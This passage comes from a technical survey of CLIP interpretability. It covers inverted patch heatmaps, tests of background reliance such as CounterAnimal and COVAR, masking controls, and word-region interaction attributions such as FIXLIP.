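$$P(i\mid z)=\frac{\pi_i\sum_n e_{i,n}}{\sum_j \pi_j\sum_n e_{j,n}}$$

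A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. Schaffer and colleagues chose its weights by hand:

1. Each patch token starts with its own evidence, in one channel per class. The class token starts with zeros in these channels.
2. Every token pays equal attention to all tokens. The value matrix multiplies their content by a constant, so the attention step adds $\alpha E_i$ to every token, where $E_i=\sum_n e_{i,n}$ is the total evidence and $\alpha$ is a number that can be chosen freely.
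3. The residual connection keeps what each token had before. The class token now contains $\alpha E_i$, and patch $n$ contains $e_{i,n}+\alpha E_i$.
4. The classification layer divides by $\alpha$. For the class token, this gives $E_i$, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Patch decoding applies the same classification layer to the patches, with a different result:

$$S_n=\frac{e_{i,n}+\alpha E_i}{\alpha}=E_i+\frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}$$

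Suppose there are four patches with evidence of 6, 1, 1 and 2 for "dog", and the object is in the first patch. (The example leaves out the constant for each class.)

| $\alpha$ | Class token before the last step | Class token's score | Decoded patch scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 16, 11, 11, 12 |
| −1 | −10 | 10 | 4, 9, 9, 8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10.06, 10.01, 10.01, 10.02 |

With $\alpha=1$, the map is brightest at the dog. With $\alpha=-1$, the class token stores the total with a minus sign, and the classification layer reverses the sign to make it positive again. The patch's own evidence has no minus sign, so the same reversal subtracts it from the total, and the patch with the most evidence for a dog gets the lowest score. With $\alpha=100$, the shared total is so much larger than the differences between patches that the map is nearly flat.

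The prediction is the same in all three versions. If the only other class is equally common and has total evidence of 2.5, the probability of "dog" is 10/12.5, or 80%. Training on the prediction loss therefore doesn't favor any one version.

The full construction also takes the logarithm of the scores, so that the usual softmax gives the exact probabilities. The logarithm is undefined for some patches when $\alpha$ is between −1 and 0, so the theorem covers $\alpha>0$ and $\alpha\le-1$. In the example, the decoded scores become 2.77, 2.40, 2.40 and 2.48 for $\alpha=1$, and 1.39, 2.20, 2.20 and 2.08 for $\alpha=-1$. Without the logarithm, the classifier still picks the most probable class for every nonzero $\alpha$, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

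The theorem guarantees the direction of the difference only on average, because a background number can resemble the object by chance. The reason is easiest to see without the logarithm. The average evidence at a background position is $\int f_0\,(f_i/f_0)=1$. At the object's position, it is

$$\int f_i\,\frac{f_i}{f_0}=\int f_0\Big(\frac{f_i}{f_0}\Big)^2=1+\mathrm{Var}_0(e_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_0$ is the variance over background positions. The average difference between object and background in the decoded map is therefore $\mathrm{Var}_0(e_i)/\alpha$. It has the same sign as $\alpha$ unless the object has the same distribution as the background, in which case nothing could locate it.

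Rescaling would hide the nearly flat map. Scores of 16, 11, 11 and 12 become 1, 0, 0 and 0.2, and so do the scores for $\alpha=100$. Flatness doesn't affect the measure $\mathcal A$ either. Without the logarithm, only the sign of $\alpha$ affects which images count as aligned, so a model with $\alpha=1{,}000$ would get the same $\mathcal A$ as one with $\alpha=1$. The theorem's flat maps are therefore not a good explanation for the middling values of real models such as DINOv2-L/14, and differences between classes are a more likely cause.

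### From the toy model to CLIP

Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't predict which regime a real model will reach. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training tends to find them. The toy model has one attention layer and needs at least one more channel than there are classes, while real encoders are often narrower. CLIP can't reserve a channel for every possible text, and the proof doesn't cover the cosine similarity CLIP uses to score images.

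The toy model also decodes patch tokens that, like CLIP's final ones, have no effect on the output. The team found the same regime at both layers in every real model of this kind. This makes it less likely that inversion is specific to tokens that receive no training signal, but the proof still doesn't cover deeper networks.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) provides some evidence that the information in a trained transformer's tokens can differ from the tokens' effect on its output. The researchers studied vision transformers fine-tuned to count objects. They trained linear models to read the count from individual tokens, and also copied tokens from one image's computation into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the object tokens, but exchanging them had no effect. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read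 from the object tokens, yet they strongly affected the answer. If only the class token feeds the output, the architecture would explain the final-layer result. The middle-layer result is more informative, because a researcher who had trouble reading the count from those tokens could have dismissed them even though the model needed them.

*TraceCLIP* took several readings from the last layer of the same frozen CLIP ViT-B/16. For objects in COCO photographs, it compared how well each reading matched the object's name inside and outside the object's bounding box.

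| What the researchers compared with the text | Highest patch inside the box (%) | Average inside minus average outside |
|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens entering the layer | 15.7 | −0.013 |
| Output of the attention step | 48.9 | 0.091 |
| Attention output plus residual | 19.2 | −0.043 |
| Finished patch tokens | 19.9 | −0.042 |
| Contributions of patches to the class token | 65.7 | 0.275 |

The same weights therefore produce an inverted map from the finished patch tokens and an aligned one from what the patches contribute to the class token. In ViT-L/14, the difference was likewise −0.048 for the finished tokens and 0.287 for the contributions. The feed-forward network does not cause the inversion, since the difference stayed at −0.046 in ViT-B/16 when the researchers replaced the network's output at every patch with the average over all patches.

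This resembles the toy model with a negative $\alpha$, where patch $n$ contributes $\alpha e_{i,n}$ to the class token and the classification layer divides by $\alpha$. The contributions are therefore 6, 1, 1 and 2 in every version, even when the decoded patch tokens are inverted. In both models, adding the residual connection makes the patch tokens unsuitable for a decoding method designed for the class token.

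CLIP doesn't match the toy model exactly. In the toy model, the attention step gives every patch the same vector, so its output alone would produce a flat map, whereas CLIP's attention output favours the object. In CLIP, the sum of the attention output and the residual is also more inverted than either part alone. This can happen because each reading includes a normalisation step, so the readings of the parts don't add up to the reading of the whole. The residual connection is clearly involved, but the table doesn't show that CLIP uses the same mechanism as the toy model.

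### The input gradient in the three versions

*The Explainability Illusion* leaves testing gradient methods to future work. Its theorem implies, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion, that the input gradient is the same in all three versions of the toy model. This is because the three versions give the same scores for every possible input, and a function's gradient doesn't depend on how a network computes the function.

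*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines two networks as functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, in which case their gradients are also the same. The paper shows that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the network by rules other than the ordinary gradient, can produce different maps for equivalent networks that are implemented differently.

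The argument requires equal scores before the softmax. Equal probabilities would not be enough, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each score's gradient if that amount depends on the image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) showed that this can give a classifier's input gradients almost any structure. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used the same method to change Grad-CAM maps radically without changing the predicted probabilities. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The theorem avoids this problem because its three versions agree on the scores as well as the probabilities.

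In the toy model, the gradient of the logarithmic score at position $n$ is

$$\frac{\partial\log E_i}{\partial z_n}=\frac{e_{i,n}}{E_i}\,\frac{\partial\log e_{i,n}}{\partial z_n}$$

If object and background vary equally, the last factor is the same at every position. The gradient is then proportional to 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which correctly ranks the dog first for every $\alpha$.

The gradient can be a poor map even when it agrees across versions. If the object varies less than the background, the evidence for the class peaks at one value of $z_n$, where the gradient is zero. A gradient map would then leave the position dark when the evidence there is strongest. The raw gradient of the real CLIP also mostly looks like speckle, as the adversarial fine-tuning experiments showed.

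### Whether inversion is a defect

Schaffer and colleagues argue that inverted maps may not need repair. CLIP's training never required the patches of a dog to match the word "dog", and the theorem shows that a model can be optimal even if they don't match. In their view, researchers who try to correct the maps are treating a by-product of training as a fault.

Most earlier work took the opposite view. Li and colleagues traced the inversion to attention between unlike regions and changed that attention. *Grounding Everything* (2023) treats separating object patches from background patches as critical to localisation, and measures how much its changes to CLIP improve it.

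Shi and colleagues go further and attribute the problem to training. They regard the spread of object information into the background as a shortcut, which they call "lazy aggregation". Throughout the training of a ViT-B/16 classifier, the patch most similar to the class token lay on the object in 42% to 44% of images, even as accuracy rose, so the problem was present from the start. Their remedy builds the class token by averaging, for each channel, only the patches whose values change least when smoothed across channels. They assume that such patches usually belong to the object. They report improvements on 12 benchmarks, including object discovery, segmentation and detection.

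These results are compatible with the finding that ViT-B/16 classifiers are aligned in more than 98% of images. That share depends only on which patch is most similar to the class token, not on how well patches match the class label. A classifier's object patches can match the right label better on average even when the patch most similar to the class token is in the background.

The study's evidence that the shortcut is a defect is mixed. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels, which left fewer background patches, raised the share of hits from 44% to 52% but lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. Larger patches give the model a coarser view of the image, which could explain the lower accuracy. They also reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10%, so even a random choice would have hit the object more often. The experiment can't separate these effects from a change in how the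 model gathers information.

The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from the map. Someone who wants to segment photographs needs high scores on the object, so an inverted map is a problem even if CLIP's predictions are perfect. The theorem gives no reason to stop looking for better readings, and *TraceCLIP* found one without changing any weights.

The theorem means that someone explaining a match score can't conclude from an inverted map that the model is faulty. CLIP may still have faults. A model that recognised boats by the water could also have an inverted map, and you couldn't tell it apart from a model with a negative $\alpha$ using the map alone.

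Changing the image can distinguish the dog patch from a background patch that is bright on the map. In the four-patch example, replacing the dog with background lowers that patch's evidence from 6 to 1 and the total from 10 to 5 in all three versions. Replacing a background patch with another that has the same evidence leaves the total at 10, however bright the original patch was on the map.

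## Hiding parts of the image to test whether CLIP uses the background

A map for "boat" that also highlights the water may be faithful, because CLIP may use the water to recognise the boat. Researchers can test this by changing or hiding the background and measuring how much CLIP's answers change.

### The same species on different backgrounds

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's accuracy on animals in common and uncommon settings. The team collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. An OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 then classified each photograph using the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The team kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy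 background went into the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the hard group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

This model's accuracy on polar bears fell from 97.62% on snow to 70.91% on grass, and its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.76% in the sky to 41.84% in trees. Other models also did worse on the hard group.

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
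|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, filtered data (DataComp) | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50 | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/16 | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

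Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies on backgrounds and that ImageNet classifiers are less affected by them. The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is weak because they used a CLIP model's errors to choose the groups of photographs. Using an ImageNet classifier's errors instead might have reversed the result. The groups also contain different photographs, so they differ in more than the background. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded.

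The team also proved that a simplified linear CLIP can learn to depend on the background. The proof assumes that each image has one object feature and one background feature, and that the background matches the class in nearly every training image. The background feature must also be less noisy than the object feature. If the object feature has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the background feature needs an average strength of at least 1.5. The model then misclassifies about half or more of the images whose background matches the other class. This isn't surprising, because the background is the better evidence under these conditions. The theorem shows that the contrastive loss doesn't prevent the model from relying on the background, but it doesn't show that web photographs meet the conditions.

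### How much of the drop comes from the background

If the background alone caused the difference between the groups, hiding it should remove the difference. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*. They used a segmentation model to outline the animal, painted everything else grey and cropped the picture around the animal. The difference shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, it stayed at about 10 points. They conclude that many of the hard photographs are harder for reasons other than the background. The background may not explain all of the 6.5-point reduction either, because cropping also made the animals larger.

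For each picture, the team used the outline that gave the correct class the highest probability. This could have selected a piece of background that suited the label, but choosing without the label left nearly the same drop, 8.8 points. Rubinstein and colleagues also cite AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input. With AlphaCLIP, the drop fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This evidence is weaker because AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels.

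Backgrounds affect CLIP's accuracy even when the objects stay the same. The Waterbirds dataset has cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. When Rubinstein and colleagues hid the backgrounds, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0%.

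CLIP may still be less dependent on such cues than other models. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well models distinguish pictures of a class from pictures that contain only misleading cues for it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. The interpretation of CounterAnimal remains unsettled, and *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the drop as evidence that CLIP partly uses the background.

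### Grouping patches and hiding each group

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hide regions inside the encoder instead of painting over them. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works as follows:

1. The encoder processes the image, and the software sorts the patch tokens into $K$ groups of similar vectors using k-means clustering. The published examples use seven groups.
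2. The encoder runs again for each group $k$ with attention to that group's patches blocked. The software sets their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero in every layer and head.
3. The software compares the new match score $s_k$ with the original score $s$.
4. Every patch in the group gets the same value on the map, $w_k$:

$$w_k=\frac{\Delta_k}{\sum_j\Delta_j},\qquad \Delta_k=s-s_k$$

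Blocking attention from the first layer onwards keeps other tokens from picking up the hidden content. If attention were blocked only in the last layer, a storage patch elsewhere in the image could still pass on a copy of that content. With seven groups, CCI needs eight runs of the model, compared with 3,073 for ScoreCAM.

The division in the last step can invert the map when hiding some groups raises the score. For example, score drops of 0.03, −0.02 and −0.02 add up to −0.01, and dividing by that sum gives weights of −3, 2 and 2. The only group that supported the match then gets the lowest weight. CCI's good deletion results suggest that this is rare.

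The table compares CCI with Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/16, using average accuracy in per cent during deletion and insertion.

| Task | Deletion, Grad-ECLIP | Deletion, CCI | Insertion, Grad-ECLIP | Insertion, CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 24.6 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| COCO image retrieval | 12.5 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO caption retrieval | 15.5 | 6.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

The improvement is large, especially for deletion. However, CCI builds its map by hiding regions, as the deletion test does, so the test suits the method. The published tables don't include another masking method, such as RISE, so they can't show whether the improvement comes from grouping the patches or from measuring the effect of hiding them.

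### Sorting errors by where the map falls

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to dispute the usual interpretation of CounterAnimal. For each wrong answer, they drew the map for the class CLIP chose and measured its overlap with the automatically outlined foreground objects and with the background. If the map mainly covered the background, they counted the error as background-driven.

ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in those groups. They therefore explain only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. In about 60% of all errors, the model confused similar-looking classes, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

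This method probably underestimates the background's influence because it misses cases where a helpful background is absent. Suppose the sky helps CLIP recognise a vulture. When the vulture sits in a tree, CLIP may mistake it for another bird of prey, and the heatmap for that wrong answer may highlight the bird. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a foreground error, although CLIP might have got the answer right with sky in the picture. The grey-background test detects this help because it removes the sky from the easy photographs too. This may be one reason the test attributes more of the drop to the background.

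### Separating the background from other changes

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a benchmark that varies backgrounds separately from other features. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object on 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a living room and a railway track. This gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 further versions of each image (four sizes, two viewpoints, two flips, a rotation, a shift and a crop), bringing the total to 396,000.

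For ViT-B/16, new backgrounds alone reduced accuracy by an average of 23.78%. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50% for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). The editing itself may have caused part of the drop, since the editing model could have altered the object despite the team's instruction to leave it intact. Having the editing model replace one typical background with another would be a useful control.

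The table gives results for seven of the 18 models. The images with a new viewpoint or a smaller object also have new backgrounds.

| Model | Accuracy, new background (%) | Accuracy, new viewpoint (%) | Accuracy, smaller object (%) | Background-driven share of errors, new background (%) | Background-driven share of errors, smaller object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 38.2 |
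| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 33.9 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 30.1 |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 55.8 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 50.7 |
| DataComp ViT-B/16 | 55.7 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 14.2 | 30.5 |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 32.7 |
| DFN-5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 30.4 |

Larger models were generally more accurate, but the share of their errors driven by the background wasn't consistently lower. Among the ViT-B/32 models, the one trained on DataComp had a larger share of background-driven errors than OpenAI's, although Agarwal and colleagues say that training on carefully filtered data such as DataComp reduces reliance on the background.

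Part of the increase for smaller objects may come from how the method sorts errors. Suppose a map highlights 98 of 196 patches, including the entire object. If the object covers 60 patches, the map's IoU is 0.61 with the object and 0.19 with the background. If the object covers only 4 patches, the values are 0.04 and 0.48. The map is equally broad in both cases, but it counts as evidence of a background-driven error in the second because the object is smaller.

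The wrong answers are better evidence because they don't depend on a heatmap. After the team shrank an elephant in an image of a railway track, CLIP labelled it "freight car". Across images with this background, CLIP often predicted "locomotive" and "bullet train" even when the object had nothing to do with trains.

### The object's effect depends on the background

Suppose a photograph shows a boat on a lake, and CLIP gives these match scores for "boat" when parts of the picture are hidden:

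| | Background visible | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Boat visible | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Boat hidden | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Hiding the boat lowers the score by 0.08 when the lake is visible and by 0.12 when it isn't. Hiding the lake lowers the score by 0.03 when the boat is visible and by 0.07 when it isn't. Each region matters more when the other is missing, because they provide some of the same evidence. The size of this interaction is

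$$0.30-0.22-0.27+0.15=-0.04$$

It would be zero if each region always had the same effect. Even a 0.03 drop in the match score can change CLIP's answer, because the multiplier enlarges small differences.

A map made by hiding one region at a time, as in CCI, uses the resulting drops in score, which are 0.08 for the boat and 0.03 for the lake. These add up to 0.11, but hiding both regions lowers the score by 0.15. If we start with both hidden and restore only one, the score rises by 0.12 for the boat or 0.07 for the lake, which add up to 0.19. Averaging the two effects for each region gives 0.10 for the boat and 0.05 for the lake. These averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the correct total of 0.15.

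But the averages don't show the interaction. They would still be 0.10 and 0.05 if hiding the boat gave a score of 0.20 and hiding the lake gave 0.25, with the other two scores unchanged. Hiding the boat would then lower the score by 0.10 whether or not the lake was visible. A heatmap with one value per region can't distinguish the two cases.

In an extreme case, either region alone keeps the score at 0.30, and it drops to 0.15 only when both are hidden. Hiding one region at a time would then suggest that neither matters, and calculating CCI would require dividing by zero.

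### What to put in place of the hidden region

Masking part of an image can change CLIP's score just because the result looks unlike the images CLIP was trained on. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to a background region associated with loggerhead turtles, and CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy on these images fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. CLIP may need the background to recognise the turtle, or the noise itself may have disrupted the model's predictions. Adding the same noise to an equally large, irrelevant region would help distinguish these explanations.

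In the boat example, suppose a grey area as large as the background lowered the score by 0.02 wherever it was placed. Most of the 0.03 drop after hiding the lake would then come from the grey itself. Hiding a boat with grey exactly along its edge can also leave evidence of the boat, because its outline is still visible.

Blurring avoids hard edges and sudden colour changes, but blurred water may still look like water, so if the score stays the same, CLIP may still be using the lake's colour and position. Agarwal and colleagues criticise black patches, noise and blur because the result depends on the choice of replacement. They argue that blocking attention preserves the kind of input the model was trained on, but this is only partly true because CLIP's standard training never leaves patches out. Blocking a group of patches also increases the attention on the remaining ones, which can change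 the score too.

Inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, produces more natural images, but the fill depends on what the model has learned to put there. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects this way, then repeated the removal with a very different inpainting model. The main difference between people and models remained in the 1,306 new scenes, so it didn't depend on a single inpainting model. A similar check would be useful for CLIP, though it wouldn't rule out errors that both inpainting models make, such as replacing a boat with more water, which strengthens the context.

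Researchers can also replace the background with a real photograph. To test object retrieval, *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) replaced everything outside the object's outline with a random COCO scene and compared the results with those from a grey fill. Using a real scene avoids large blank areas, but the new scene can also affect CLIP's scores. If CLIP labels a boat pasted onto a railway track "locomotive", the track may have raised the score for "locomotive" without lowering the score for "boat". Researchers should therefore report the match score for the original prompt as well as the accuracy, and average the results over many backgrounds.

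### When the map and the test agree or disagree

The table shows how to interpret a map for a named object after hiding that object and comparing the result with suitable controls.

| | Score relies on the object | Score does not rely on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the object | The map agrees with the test | The map highlights an object that the score doesn't need |
| Map off the object | The map misses evidence that the score needs | The map may correctly show the use of context |

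When the heatmap highlights the object and hiding the object lowers the score, the two results support each other, but they don't establish grounding.

A heatmap can also highlight an object that the score doesn't depend on. An attention map might highlight a boat because it stands out, even if CLIP recognises the scene by the water. Hiding the boat can test this, but the score may stay the same only because the water provides the same evidence. Before concluding that the boat has no effect, we should also compare the scores with and without the boat while the water is hidden.

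If a heatmap highlights areas outside the object, but hiding the object lowers CLIP's score, the heatmap has missed something important to the score. This happened with the inverted maps for objects placed in random noise.

In the remaining case, the map highlights areas outside the object and the score doesn't rely on the object, so a map that looks wrong may be faithful. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel that CLIP labels correctly while the CCI map highlights the surrounding water. To confirm that the water matters, one would replace the highlighted area and check that the score falls more than it does after replacing an equally large area elsewhere. Spots that appear for every prompt may fail this test. For CCI, the test should use a method other than blocking attention, because the map already records the effect of blocking attention to each group.

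In the boat example, the score relies on both the boat and the lake, so a faithful map should highlight both, with the lake dimmer. Its IoU would be low because the highlighted area extends beyond the boat's outline. A map with bright spots in an irrelevant patch of sky would have a similarly low IoU, but hiding those spots would barely change the score.

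## Captions with several objects and the question of which word goes with which region

Hiding one region of an image tests its match with a single word. With a caption such as "a black dog and a white cat", a heatmap that covers both animals doesn't show which words matched which animal. CLIP could match "dog" with the dog and "cat" with the cat, or mix them up, and the heatmap might look the same.

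### One text vector for the whole caption

The caption enters the raw input gradient only through its scaled embedding $\hat t$. Two captions with the same text embedding therefore have the same gradient map, whatever their words. If $\hat t$ is a sum of parts $t_w$, one for each word, the gradient is a sum too:

$$\nabla_x s=\sum_w\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert}J^{\top}\big(t_w-(t_w\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\big)$$

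As before, $J$ contains the derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the pixels. The caption's map is the sum of one map per word, and the sum alone doesn't determine the separate maps.

Prompting CLIP with each word on its own gives one map per word, but each map explains the score for that word alone, not the score for the full caption. In the caption, the token for "dog" can carry information from "black", which the prompt "dog" doesn't contain.

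### Scores for pairs of words and regions

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) separate the attributions for different words by giving a value to every pair of a text token and an image patch. Their score is the dot product of an image embedding $g(a)$ and a text embedding $h(b)$, and they choose two reference inputs without content, a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$.

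The method moves each input in a straight line from its reference to its actual value and adds up the encoder's gradients along the way, in 50 steps. This splits the change in each embedding into parts:

$$g(a)-g(r_a)=\sum_i U_i,\qquad h(b)-h(r_b)=\sum_j T_j$$

Here $U_i$ is the part due to patch $i$ and $T_j$ the part due to token $j$. The value of a pair is $A_{ij}=U_i\cdot T_j$, and all the pairs together give

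$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

where $f$ is the score. Apart from the error of using 50 steps, this is exact. It has the same form as the interaction between the boat and the lake, with the image and the caption in place of the two regions.

Moeller and colleagues then assume that the three scores with a reference input are close to zero, so that the pair values add up to the match score. This assumption is doubtful for CLIP. In *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), images of random noise matched object names about as well as photographs with more than six to eight objects. A black image may behave differently from noise, but an image without content doesn't automatically score zero. It is safer to read the pair values as a breakdown of the interaction between image and caption, which leaves out whatever either contributes alone.

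The table uses invented figures to show what a single heatmap loses. The left half pairs each word with the correct region, and in the right half the words are swapped.

| | Dog's region | Cat's region | Dog's region, swapped | Cat's region, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "cat" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sum over words | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The bottom row is the image heatmap, which is the same in both halves. A heatmap over the words would also be the same, because each word's values add up to 0.12 in both halves. The heatmaps lose more information as the input grows. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 5,880 patch-token pairs, but the image and text heatmaps together give only 225 independent numbers.

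### Testing the pairs

Moeller and colleagues compared their method with three other ways of scoring pairs. For the pointing game, they used about 3,500 captioned COCO pictures and drew maps for the object names in the captions. They also ran deletion and insertion tests on the image patches, leaving the caption unchanged. The table shows the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

| Pair method | Pointing game (%) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
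|---|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0 | 16.33 | 24.43 |
| Interaction-CAM (gradients at one point) | 54.6 | 21.04 | 20.47 |
| InteractionLIME (fitted substitute model) | 34.9 | 20.25 | 20.58 |
| Similarity of final patch and text tokens | 21.4 | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| Random order | – | 20.47 | 20.47 |

Ranking patches by comparing the final tokens directly did worse than deleting patches at random, as one would expect from an inverted map. But the deletion and insertion tests don't check which word goes with which region, because they rank patches by a single number each, found by adding up the values over the words.

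A better check of the pairing used pictures with two different objects. The value between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The value between the name and the other object's box was negative in only 65.6%, so the wrong object didn't count against the match in about a third of cases. Moeller and colleagues often saw positive values for the wrong object in scenes where the two usually appear together, such as kitchens and tennis courts. Such scenes also made up about half of the cases in which less than 20% of an object's positive values fell inside its box. Some of these apparent failures may accurately reflect how CLIP uses context.

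The values come from tokens just before the encoders' final layer, and these tokens have already exchanged information. A high value at a patch on the dog therefore doesn't prove that the dog's pixels produced it. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge this and don't guarantee that their attributions are faithful.

### Hiding words and patches together

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIXLIP, hides random sets of patches and words and records the score each time. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, where $M$ is the set of tokens left visible:

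$$\hat s(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Each token has an effect, $e_i$, and each pair of tokens, whether a word and a patch, two words, or two patches, has an extra effect, $e_{ij}$, when both are visible. Each token stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. A higher $p$ keeps the masked images closer to ordinary photographs. The fitted pair effects are weighted Banzhaf interactions, which differ from Shapley interactions in how much weight they give to masks of different sizes.

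This is practical because CLIP encodes images and text separately. Encoding 1,024 masked images and 2,048 masked captions takes 3,072 encoder runs, but comparing every image with every caption gives about 2.1 million scores, the number Baniecki and colleagues used. ViT-B/16 with 30 text tokens still has 25,425 possible pairs, so for larger inputs they first select the most important tokens.

They also prove that collapsing the pairs into an ordinary heatmap gives token $i$ the value $e_i+p\sum_j e_{ij}$. In the dog and cat example, with $p=0.5$ and no other effects, each region gets 0.06 whether the pairing is right or swapped.

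To test the pairing of words with regions, the team joined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote prompts that named one to four of the objects. The score is the share of total attribution with the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere. Random values would score 0.25.

| Method on ViT-B/32 | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
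| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single tokens | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Pair method of Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP, $p=0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Grad-ECLIP and the Shapley values score low because they give only one value per patch. Each has the same image map for all four words, so it will score near chance however accurate that map is. The algebra already implies that a single map can't express which word goes with which region, so the test is more informative about the two pair methods, which could have failed.

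The ranking changes when explanations are judged by how well they predict the scores of masked inputs. FIXLIP did best, and the competing methods reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the gradient pairs' weak performance to the missing single-token effects. But FIXLIP has an advantage in this test because it fits its values to masked scores, and Moeller and colleagues did not set out to explain single-token effects.

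Pair values can also reveal a faulty match that would look correct in a tidy heatmap. In one FIXLIP example, the strongest pair joined the word "doll" to an image patch with "dollar" written on it. The written word raised the score, as it did for the apple labelled "iPod".

### Captions with the same words in a different order

Adjectives and relations are harder to bind to the right objects than nouns are, because a caption can be wrong even when every word in it fits the picture. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced the ARO benchmark to test how models handle attributes, relations and word order, and found that several models scored at or below chance.

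CLIP hasn't changed since, and it still scores poorly in more recent tests. Kang and colleagues report 61.8% for ViT-B/16 on ARO's attribute test, where guessing gives 50%. NegCLIP, a model fine-tuned on deliberately confusing wrong captions, reaches 72.4%. Research on newer models uses finer versions of the test. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the objects and vocabulary fixed and changes only which of several similar objects the question is about. A model may find the right object but answer with its neighbour's attribute, and measuring overlap with a bounding box can't detect this error.

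The same gap separates a good heatmap for "dog" from grounding "the brown dog left of the cat". Take a photograph that fits this phrase, and its mirror image, with invented match scores:

| | "the brown dog left of the cat" | "the brown dog right of the cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on the left | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mirror image | 0.31 | 0.30 |

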